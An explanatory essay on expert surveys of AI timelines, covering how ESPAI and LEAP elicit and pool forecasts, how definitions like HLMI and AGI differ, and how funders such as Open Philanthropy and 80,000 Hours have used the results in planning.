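# Expert surveys of AI timelines as a guide to decisions about preparation

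## What do timeline surveys ask, and which decisions depend on the answer?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Researchers have collected such forecasts by questionnaire since the 1970s, and on a large scale since 2016. They usually ask when machines will be able to do everything people can, and how likely the result is to be disastrous. Funders, AI companies and governments cite the answers when they judge how long they have to prepare.

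A foundation that wants more research on keeping AI systems safe could fund doctorates and first academic posts, which turn a graduate into an established researcher in about ten years, or it could pay people who are already trained to finish particular projects within two. If machines that can do all of a researcher's work arrive in 2030, the students will still be in training and the money will have bought very little. If the machines arrive in 2055, a foundation that funded only short projects will have missed nearly two decades of work from people it could have trained. Even if the foundation knew everything about the students and the projects, it would still need a view on when the machines will arrive to choose between them.

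Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives other examples of the same kind. Outreach to school and university students is worth much less if the date is 2027 than if it is 2035 or 2045, and so is backing candidates for junior political office, who need years to reach influential posts. The sums at stake are large. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion in AI grants from their main donor in 2026. For comparison, 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts total philanthropic funding of AI safety up to the middle of that year at under $5 billion.

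### Who asks, and whom

The best-known source of AI timeline estimates is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The respondents have recently published at leading AI venues, and most finish the survey in about 15 minutes. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, the questions stay almost identical from round to round so that changes in opinion are visible.

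*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed them every month since June 2025 and ties part of their pay to the accuracy of their forecasts.

LEAP also includes superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most of them finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. They are mostly outsiders to AI, unlike ESPAI's respondents, who know AI well but have no particular record as forecasters.

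### A timeline is a curve

A careful forecaster has a probability in mind for every year, though people often quote a timeline as a single year. Each probability is the chance that the AI in question exists by that year, so it is small for next year, larger for 2040 and larger still for 2070. Plotted, these probabilities form a rising curve called the arrival distribution. A percentile date is the year in which the curve reaches a given probability. The 50th percentile is the median date, by which the AI is as likely as not to have arrived.

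The spring 2026 round of LEAP shows how much a single year leaves out. The question concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. Supposing that they do, the median expert put a 25% chance on its happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. "AGI by 2050" drops the 26-year spread between the outer dates, and it also drops the condition. Multiplying through by the 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which pushes the point of even odds into the late 2050s. (This is rough, since it multiplies medians of separate answers.)

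For the foundation, the early part of the curve matters most. Students who start in 2027 finish around 2037, and by the panel's figures there is more than an 80% chance that they would be ready in time. But Murphy and colleagues report that leaders of the top AI companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, which would make every ten-year grant too late.

### What counts as arrival

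ESPAI asks about two milestones, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the 2023 wording for HLMI, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL exists when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Both questions tell respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both add, "Think feasibility, not adoption."

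The 2023 survey's date for HLMI was 2047, and its date for the automation of all occupations was 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are so far apart, though one would expect them to be close because occupations consist largely of tasks. Unlike the occupations question, the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The 2047 date therefore leaves out any delay that a major war or economic collapse might cause, and planners who want the unconditional odds have to allow for it.

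AGI has no agreed definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight definitions of AGI and related ideas in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the policy research organisation RAND, and choose one about economically valuable work. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote a much tighter one for LEAP. Even the meaning of HLMI has changed. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that set a lower bar for HLMI.

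| Term | Source | Work covered | Standard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | ESPAI | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than people |
| FAOL | ESPAI | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than people |
| HLMI, older sense | Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | At least as good as a typical human | No limit given |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile | Up to five times the cost of human labor |
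| AGI | Sarma and colleagues | Most economically valuable work | At or above human level | No limit given |

The differences are large enough to reverse a conclusion. AGI in LEAP's sense could be on sale even if no robot could rewire a house and the system cost four times as much as the employee it outperforms. The definition of HLMI rules out both conditions.

The ESPAI dates are forecasts of when AI capabilities will first exist, not of when they will change the economy. Sarma and colleagues separate the year a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the year it enters common use and the year it visibly affects jobs, productivity or security. Electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster, so the lag for AI may be far shorter, but a labor ministry would still be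 misreading the question if it took 2047 as the date of mass unemployment. Even the RAND report describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the wording of the question rules out.

### How ESPAI 2023 arrived at its date

Grace and colleagues listed about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. In a pilot, they offered $50 to one random group of 1,003 people and nothing to another group of 1,003, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone. They sent the main invitations on 15 October 2023, followed by several reminders, and closed the survey on 24 October with 2,778 responses, 15% of the working addresses.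 They described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid drawing in mainly people with strong views about risk.

No respondent saw the whole questionnaire, because the software randomly assigned people to different questions and to different versions of the same question. For all questions about dates, half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (fixed-probabilities questions). The other half estimated how likely the event was within 10, 20 and 50 years (fixed-years questions). For HLMI the last figure was 40 years, a mistake in an earlier round that AI Impacts kept so that the rounds would stay comparable. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the two halves comes from the wording or from chance, not from systematic differences in who answered.

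Each respondent supplied three points on a curve. The team removed sets of answers in which the probability fell over time, since the probability that something exists by a given year cannot be lower for a later year. It also converted entries such as "2033" to "10 years" and replaced "never" with 100 million years. It then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This standard curve starts at zero and rises towards 100%, and two adjustable numbers set its shape and spread. Two numbers usually cannot fit three points exactly, so the curve only approximates the person's answers, and its values between and beyond the three points come from the choice of curve.

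The last step was pooling, that is, combining many people's forecasts into one. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that HLMI exists by year t, and so on up to the N-th person, the published curve is their plain average:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

For HLMI, N was 1,714. The headline date of 2047 is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

2047 therefore need not be the year a typical respondent would pick. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90% and another puts it at 10%. The average is 50%, so the pooled median date is 2040, although neither researcher thinks the chance of HLMI by then is 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the pooling require judgement.

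### Sorting decisions by lead time

Whether a date matters to a decision depends on lead time, the time between starting a piece of preparation and its being ready to use. Preparation that takes ten years is a bet on at least ten years remaining. The main kinds, from slow to fast, look something like this:

- Training people. This is the foundation's ten-year option, and the most exposed to an early arrival. It cannot easily be switched on and off either, since Sarma and colleagues note that a supply of talent needs sustained cultivation.
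- Building institutions, such as a public body that can test AI systems or a standing forum for talks between governments. The money can move in a year; the competent staff and the trust of other governments take longer.
- Passing laws. A government can wait for job losses to appear before it pays out more unemployment insurance, but Sarma and colleagues warn that the legislative and administrative work behind such a scheme takes years.
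- Funding technical research. A well-defined project can finish in two years. A new research programme takes much longer to mature, so this category straddles the foundation's two options.
- Responding to an emergency, for instance a model that turns out to give real help with designing a pathogen. The response has to come within days or weeks, and its quality depends almost entirely on what the slower kinds of preparation have already put in place.

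Instead of betting on a date, planners can decide in advance how they will change course if they observe a particular event, called a trigger. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise their assumptions when AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or when AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. A trigger helps only if it leaves enough time to carry out the planned response. It can work for an emergency drill or a short research contract, but it will often come too late for a ten-year career, so funders of such careers have to rely on a forecast.

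Some preparations are worth making on any timeline, and the RAND report counts the technical expertise to evaluate AI systems among them. But even that expertise takes time to build, and the report acknowledges that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations it discusses would not be ready in time to be useful.

### Three jobs for one questionnaire

So far we have discussed the surveys only as a way to estimate how much time is left. People also use them to estimate how likely a disaster is, and to show that worrying about one is respectable. A survey can serve one of these purposes well and fail at another.

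To rely on an estimate of the time left, we need evidence that the forecasters' earlier predictions came true about as often as their probabilities implied, on questions precise enough to settle. Grace and colleagues say their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and offer the results as one piece of evidence among several. LEAP's designers hope to learn whether people who forecast accurately on questions that settle soon also hold distinctive views about distant ones. Nobody can yet check whether that accuracy carries over to a question about 2050.

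The likelihood of disaster is a separate quantity, since someone can expect HLMI in 2030 and still think it safe. In its main question on this, ESPAI asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among outcomes that range from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A track record is of little help here, because nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of human extinction. A decision-maker needs arguments for how a disaster would come about and tests of whether AI systems behave as those arguments imply, and the median of the respondents' percentages provides neither. Funders pay to reduce the danger, and the median doesn't measure how much a given grant or law would do so.

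One early motive for these surveys was to find out whether concern about AI risk was respectable. Müller and Bostrom sent out their questionnaire partly because some people took the risks of advanced AI seriously while others ignored them or thought them science fiction, and they wanted to know how opinion was distributed. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, gives a similar reason in AI Impacts' FAQ: people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about an existential catastrophe, and if that were true the public could reasonably feel reassured. A survey can refute that assumption even if the researchers' dates are guesses and all wrong by forty years, because the assumption is about what researchers believe.

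This third use does require a fair sample. The danger is non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer hold different views from those who don't. A panel of thirty excellent forecasters might give the best available estimate of the date, but we would learn almost nothing from it about opinion among AI researchers. Even a perfectly representative poll of twenty thousand researchers, which would show what they think, could still give the foundation a poor estimate of how long its students have.

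## What dates have researchers given?

In 1973 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. He asked how many years it would take for a computer to show intelligence at the level of an adult human. The median answer was 50 years, or the early 2020s, and many of the others picked 20 years or more than 50. Michie did not ask for probabilities, so the poll does not measure how confident his respondents were.

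The surveys that people still quote for dates begin about forty years later. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom wrote to attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI society, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. The median respondent gave HLMI, in the older and weaker sense of the term, a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The median 50% date was 2040 among people from the AGI conferences and 2050 among the most-cited authors.

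ESPAI began in 2016 with 352 authors from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. Its pooled curve for HLMI reached 10% in 2025 and 50% in 2061. Late in 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers of the same kind for *Forecasting AI Progress*. The 50% date for machines that can do every or almost every human task was 2060. AI Impacts repeated ESPAI in the summer of 2022 with 738 respondents, and the 50% date was again 2060. (Articles from that year give 2059, but small code changes and better data cleaning later moved it by a year.) In the 2023 round, the 50% date was 2047.

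| Survey | Asked | Who answered | Answers | Milestone | 10% date | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie | Published 1973 | Computer scientists in or near AI | 67 | Intelligence at adult human level | – | About 2023 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Conference participants, Greek AI society, most-cited authors | 170 | HLMI, older sense | 2022 | 2040 |
| ESPAI | 2016 | Authors at two AI conferences | 352 | HLMI | 2025 | 2061 |
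| ESPAI | 2016 | The same | 352 | FAOL | 2036 | 2138 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | 296 | Every or almost every human task | – | 2060 |
| ESPAI | 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | HLMI | 2029 | 2060 |
| ESPAI | 2022 | The same | 738 | FAOL | – | 2164 |
| ESPAI | 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 1,714 | HLMI | 2027 | 2047 |
| ESPAI | 2023 | The same | 774 | FAOL | 2037 | 2116 |
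| LEAP, wave 8 | 2026 | AI experts | At least 264, with the superforecasters | AGI, if recognised before 2100 | – (25% by 2039) | 2050 |
| LEAP, wave 8 | 2026 | Superforecasters | See above | The same | – | 2047 |

In 2016, researchers' pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years. That period shortened to 38 years in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The period for a 10% chance also shortened, from nine years to seven and then four. The October 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance that HLMI would exist before a student starting a doctorate that autumn could finish it.

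### The jump between 2022 and 2023

Nearly all the change in ESPAI's HLMI date happened between two rounds fifteen months apart. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the earlier round closed on 3 August 2022, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the next round, in October 2023, respondents had seen ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first Claude models, as well as two widely publicised open letters about AI safety. AI Impacts had also widened the survey from two venues to six, which could have changed the result by bringing in different people, but Grace and colleagues checked and found no notable effect on opinion. Most likely, researchers saw what the new models could do and changed their minds, but the survey can't prove this because the two rounds did not follow the same individuals.

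Oddly, the rest of the questionnaire showed little change. Both rounds asked about the same 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a song that passes for a star's own work. The pooled date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average change was one year. The HLMI date moved thirteen times as far. Part of the difference arises because the pooled forecast already put most of the tasks less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move. But it also suggests that the HLMI date reflects a general sense of how fast AI is progressing more than a judgment about particular abilities, and that a good or bad year for AI can move it by a decade.

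FAOL gives another reason for caution. Between 2016 and 2022 its 50% date moved 26 years *later*, from 2138 to 2164, while the HLMI date moved a year earlier. It then came forward by 48 years in a single round. Chance is not a good explanation for that last change: among respondents who answered fixed-probabilities questions, Grace and colleagues calculate that random variation would produce a difference that large only about once in 200 surveys. Yet two questions about nearly the same achievement should not drift in opposite directions for six years if respondents have a settled view of it. (The 2023 team also asked which existing occupation would be among the last to go. The largest group of answers, 91, named jobs in computing and mathematics.)

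In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed a small group of people who had answered in 2016. The group's pooled 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant. The result still shows that researchers were not coming to expect HLMI sooner during the years when the overall date stayed the same.

### Results published in 2026

AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The subtitle of its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the respondents' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The announcement gives no year for HLMI or FAOL.

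Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent in the 2024 round did not expect AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In the 2023 round, the pooled answer to a similar question was 27 years, or about 2050, so there is no sign that researchers had moved to earlier dates for mathematics. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, the same month the survey came out.

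The 21-month delay between asking and publishing matters to anyone who treats these surveys as current opinion. When Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in April 2026, the latest large survey they could cite was from October 2023. The 2024 round is newer, but its respondents answered before any of the 2025 and 2026 models existed.

The LEAP panel gives much earlier dates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The definition in the Institute's post requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, but a footnote describes a harder bar, which is to beat the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

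The experts' median date of 2050, and the 2039 and 2065 dates on either side of it, come from this wave. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Both groups gave an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, and both medians apply only if it does.

The LEAP experts' median date for AGI is 2050, three years after ESPAI's 2023 date for HLMI. This is surprisingly late, because LEAP's AGI needs no robots and can cost five times as much as a person, so it should arrive well before HLMI. The panel had also seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. The wording explains some of the gap. Panelists were forecasting when their colleagues would *agree* that AGI exists, and a panelist who expects a long argument over the definition should add a few years. LEAP's experts also include economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress than people who publish at machine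 learning conferences. Given these differences, the later date isn't a sign that researchers have become more sceptical since 2023.

A better measure of recent change is a question that the Forecasting Research Institute asked in the summer of 2025 and repeated nine months later. Panelists estimated how likely AI is to reach each level by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a level 7 technology, electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because these averages cover the same people, a different mix of respondents can't explain the rise. Three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

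### How widely individuals disagree

A pooled date can hide wide disagreement. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the median individual answers for FAOL from the 2016 survey as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. The typical respondent therefore thought full automation had less than a 10% chance of being feasible by 2036. The pooled curve still reached 10% in that year because a minority thought it far more likely. Similarly, if 85 people out of 100 say 2% and the other 15 say 55%, the average is about 10%, even though nobody gave that answer.

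Later rounds look similar. When the team reconstructed each respondent's curve in 2022, the curves covered nearly the whole chart. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that most combinations of a date and a probability have somebody who roughly endorses them. The 2023 chart has a narrower band around the pooled curve. Grace and colleagues explain that the band shows how precisely they know the average, and that it narrowed because more people answered, not because respondents had converged.

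Many researchers also seem unaware of how much their forecasts differ. The 2023 team asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 44% said "not much". The forecasts vary so widely that some of that 44% must be wrong about what their colleagues think.

Where respondents studied explains a little of the variation in their forecasts. In 2023, those who earned their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, a gap nearly as large as the change in the overall forecast since 2022. The gap was much wider in 2016, when Asian respondents expected HLMI in about 30 years and North Americans in about 74.

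Experts disagree with one another, and each expert is also uncertain about their own forecast. LEAP's range of 2039 to 2065 shows how uncertain a typical expert is. Adamczewski thinks brief summaries of ESPAI should give a range instead of the median year. Combining the answers about tasks with those about occupations, he suggests a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

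### Academics, companies, safety specialists and superforecasters

Murphy and colleagues report that the leaders of AI companies give dates of 2026 to 2029, about two decades earlier than the medians from ESPAI's mostly academic sample and LEAP's experts. The best-known figures from the companies are public statements by a few executives, which are weaker evidence of what their thousands of employees believe than a survey would be.

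Company leaders might give early dates partly because they see models months before outsiders do and know how much computing power the next ones will get. But they also have investors to persuade, and a person who thinks AGI is fifty years off is unlikely to found a company to build it. Salesmanship can't fully explain the early dates, because Todd finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about the 18 months to October 2026, while most other forecasters underestimated progress. Still, an executive who is right about next year's models could be wrong about how much work remains after them.

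Some specialists in AI risk give dates just as early. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, forecasts when a company would rather do its research with AI and no human researchers than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all six authors say this point will probably come in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of its coming before 2029. They changed their minds after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

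The 2027 and 2047 dates are for different milestones, since an AI that replaces AI researchers may still be unable to wire a house. But most of the twenty-year gap is real disagreement. In 2023, ESPAI also asked its respondents when AI would be able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper, which is close to the 2027 milestone. Their pooled date was 19 years away, or about 2042, only five years before their date for HLMI. So the two groups mainly disagree about when AI will be able to do AI research. They are much closer on how long everything else would take after that. Three years of new evidence also separate their answers.

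Selection probably plays a part here as well. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to give up another career to work on its risks, so a survey of safety specialists will find early dates even if the evidence is neutral. The same thing seems to have happened earlier with attendees of the AGI conferences, whose median date was ten years earlier than that of the most-cited authors. On the other hand, specialists have usually spent far more than 15 minutes on the question. Their early dates could mean that the job attracts people who already expect AGI soon, or that careful study of the subject leads people to expect it, and we can't tell which from the surveys.

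In the spring of 2026, superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than the experts. They might have been expected to be the most conservative group, because they tend to start from how often things have happened in the past, and nothing like AGI has happened before. They gave 2047 for AGI, while the experts gave 2050. For the year in which an AI first succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, superforecasters said 2028, experts said 2030 and the general public said 2037. Superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's impact about twice as much as the experts since the previous summer, perhaps because they had started lower. The three-year difference on AGI is small compared with the 26 years between the experts' own 25% and 75% dates.

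Other forecasting methods give earlier dates than the large surveys. Sarma and colleagues report central estimates in the 2030s both from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and from models that extrapolate from the growth of computing power and spending. The definitions of AGI used in these methods vary, and many are easier to meet than HLMI. Traders can also update market prices the day after a new model appears.

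Near-term results have not yet shown whether to trust shorter or longer timelines. The research group Epoch AI split respondents to a survey about AI progress in 2025 by whether they expected HLMI by 2030, and found that the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate (*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*). People can agree on next year's test scores and still be decades apart on AGI, because they disagree about whether better scores will lead to large effects outside the tests.

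### A survey result that contains no date

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Twenty-four experienced researchers worked on it from the summer of 2024, covering 17 topics. The report also includes a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI.

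It is tempting to read this as three quarters of researchers saying that AGI is far away. But the question was about a method and mentioned no year. To get from one to the other, we need to know how soon the respondent thinks somebody will find a method that does work:

P(AGI by 2035) = P(current approaches get there by 2035) + P(they do not) × P(a new approach gets there by 2035, if they do not)

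Suppose two researchers both put the first term at 10%, and both tick "unlikely". One thinks the field is good at inventing new methods and gives a new approach a 50% chance by 2035, so her total is 10% + 90% × 50%, or 55%. The other gives it a 5% chance, so his total is 14.5%. The survey records the same answer for both, although only the first thinks AGI is more likely than not by 2035.

The opposite mistake is also possible, since a researcher who thinks scaling will work may still expect it to take until 2060. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. By early 2025, companies were already training models to reason through problems by trial and error, as well as feeding them more text. Respondents who counted that as a new approach were answering a different question from those who saw it as a continuation of the old one. The 76% figure counts against forecasts that depend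 entirely on making today's systems bigger, but not against forecasts that AGI will come soon because researchers will find a better approach.

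## How have funders, companies and governments used the surveys?

The best-documented decision that drew on a survey came in 2016, when the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made AI risk one of its main priorities. Even then, Open Philanthropy used the survey to check an estimate it had reached mostly by other means. In most other cases, a survey was one item in a list of evidence, and the list for one of the largest changes of strategy included no surveys.

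An organisation can cite a survey as background, put the survey's number into a calculation, or move money or staff because of the result. Citations are the easiest to find, but they are weak evidence of influence because an organisation that has already decided to act can add a survey to its reasons. A better test is whether the organisation would have decided differently if the survey had given a date of 2100. Organisations rarely say this publicly, but Open Philanthropy came close.

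### Open Philanthropy in 2016

In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence on timelines for the funder's investigation of AI risk. In most of the surveys he considered, the respondents were mostly not AI scientists, were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or had not been picked by an objective rule. He trusted only one group, the most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Their median answers were a 10% chance of HLMI (in its older, weaker sense) by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Their mean answers were later, at 2034, 2072 and 2168, because some people gave very distant dates.

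He had doubts about this group too. People who have no idea how long a technology will take may say 10 to 50 years, because a sooner date sounds rash and a later one sounds overconfident. On a chart of past predictions, the median forecast seemed to have moved about a year later for every year that passed, which is what this habit would produce. He said we know "very little" about HLMI timelines. His own 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years, and he thought he might have said 15 to 90 on another day. But he still found the surveys informative, because experts could have agreed that HLMI was at least a century away and did not.

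Seven months later, Holden Karnofsky, one of the funder's leaders, wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years was 10% or more. He used the term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The most-cited researchers had given HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2024 (median) or 2034 (mean), and he noted that both dates fell within 20 years. The mean date did so by only two years. He also thought that HLMI was mostly harder to achieve than transformative AI, so a 10% chance of HLMI implied roughly a 10% chance, or more, of transformative AI.

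Karnofsky did not rely heavily on the survey. He suspected that respondents were answering off the cuff, without breaking the problem into parts. They might be unusually enthusiastic about AI, which would make their dates too early. They might also be projecting past progress forward without allowing for the people and money then pouring into the field, which would make their dates too late. He gave more weight to long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were working with three other researchers on a list of the core unsolved problems in AI. The list did not look especially long, and the group's combined views also pointed to at least a 10% chance within 20 years. Karnofsky acknowledged that the three advisers were friends of his and not a representative sample.

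Karnofsky wrote that he would have thought about the issue "quite differently" if the surveys had put the 10% date much later. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he added that if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years were negligible, AI would still have been a focus area, but not such a high priority that year. Together, these statements imply that a survey with a 10% date of, say, 2090 could have led to a smaller commitment. He therefore did more than cite the surveys, but this doesn't show that they caused the commitment, because the advisers' estimate already supported the same conclusion.

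Karnofsky used a 20-year window because he thought foundations were best at slow work, such as supporting a field while it grows, and 20 years was urgent by that standard. A date within that window also weakened an objection he had once taken seriously, that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that safety research done in 2016 would be irrelevant.

Open Philanthropy did shift resources toward AI, committing more senior staff time to it than to any other focus area that year. Staff time was scarcer than money. By October 2016 it had also given about $7.5 million to work on AI risk, including $5.5 million to launch a research centre under Stuart Russell at Berkeley, according to an article excerpted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A belief about timelines contributed to these decisions,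 but the survey's documented influence on that belief is small.

### The funder's own forecasts and models

Open Philanthropy worked hard to find better evidence than surveys. In 2016 Muehlhauser studied the history of the field in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, partly to see whether the funder should discount new predictions because old ones had been too optimistic. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and found it hard to learn much of value, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to score. Also in 2019, the funder commissioned its own questions about AI progress from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, describes 111 questions with horizons from six months to more than six years. Most would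 resolve soon enough for the funder to learn from them, unlike a survey forecast of a date such as 2060.

It also built models. The best known, "biological anchors", estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a human brain and when somebody will be able to afford it. The model gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* called the report on this model "likely to affect millions of dollars in funding", which is a commentator's expectation and not a record of grants.

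In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky discussed an expert survey alongside these reports, many of which Open Philanthropy had produced to inform its grantmaking. One of them ignored the details of the technology and considered only how long people had been trying to build such AI, how many researchers and how much computation they had used, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance by 2036 | Chance around mid-century | Chance by 2100 |
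|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | About 20% | About 50% by 2060 | About 70% |
| Biological anchors | More than 10% | About 50% by 2055 | About 80% |
| Past effort only | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own view | More than 10% | About 50% by 2060 | About two thirds |

Karnofsky's figures for 2060 and 2100 are close to both the survey's and the biological anchors figures, and he didn't publish how much weight he gave each source, so it is unclear whether he took them from the survey. In his text, he uses the survey mainly to answer sceptics who might ask why experts don't accept his argument if it is right. He could reply that his probabilities were not far from those of AI researchers. He added that the researchers didn't seem to be thinking very hard about the question. In his view, relying only on them would be like relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change,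 since people who build a technology have only part of the picture.

He also argued against waiting for a mature field of AI forecasting to reach a consensus. He wrote that there may not be time, that an idea attracts critics who could refute it as it gains influence, and that anyone who always demands a consensus first will never be early to an important problem. The point about critics is a good reason to publish an argument, but a weaker reason to spend money on it. The point about time depends on when AI will arrive, which is disputed, though it needs only a modest chance that AI comes soon. A funder who accepts this reasoning will act without the support of a survey, but a strong consensus on a late date could still deter them, as it might have done in 2016.

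Critics have since accused Open Philanthropy of giving its timelines too much influence. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* claims that the organisation's dates were badly reasoned and "were in control of funding". The post presents this as a belief for readers to fact-check, so it doesn't settle how much the dates mattered. The criticism also concerns the funder's own beliefs, which by 2021 rested mainly on its technical reports.

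### A career adviser changes strategy

The nonprofit 80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers. Its review of expert opinion, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, compared the years by which five groups saw a 25% chance of AGI. Company leaders said 2026, Metaculus forecasters said 2027, and Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters with a strong interest in AI, said about 2029. The 2023 ESPAI results put the year at about 2032 for published AI researchers. A group of superforecasters questioned in 2022, before ChatGPT, said 2047. The definitions of AGI differed between groups, and the one for company leaders was unclear.

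The reviewer was sceptical of the researchers' numbers because their answers about tasks and occupations were inconsistent, and because doing AI research is a different skill from forecasting it. He put "some weight" on every group and concluded that AGI before 2030 was a realistic possibility, although many experts expected it much later. This is the closest any case here comes to using a survey in a calculation, but he did not state the weights or give a probability. He compared the situation to boarding an aircraft that 30% of experts expect to explode. The comparison is a persuasive argument for taking a risk seriously, but it is less useful to an organisation deciding how much of its other work to give up, because people give up very little by staying off a plane.

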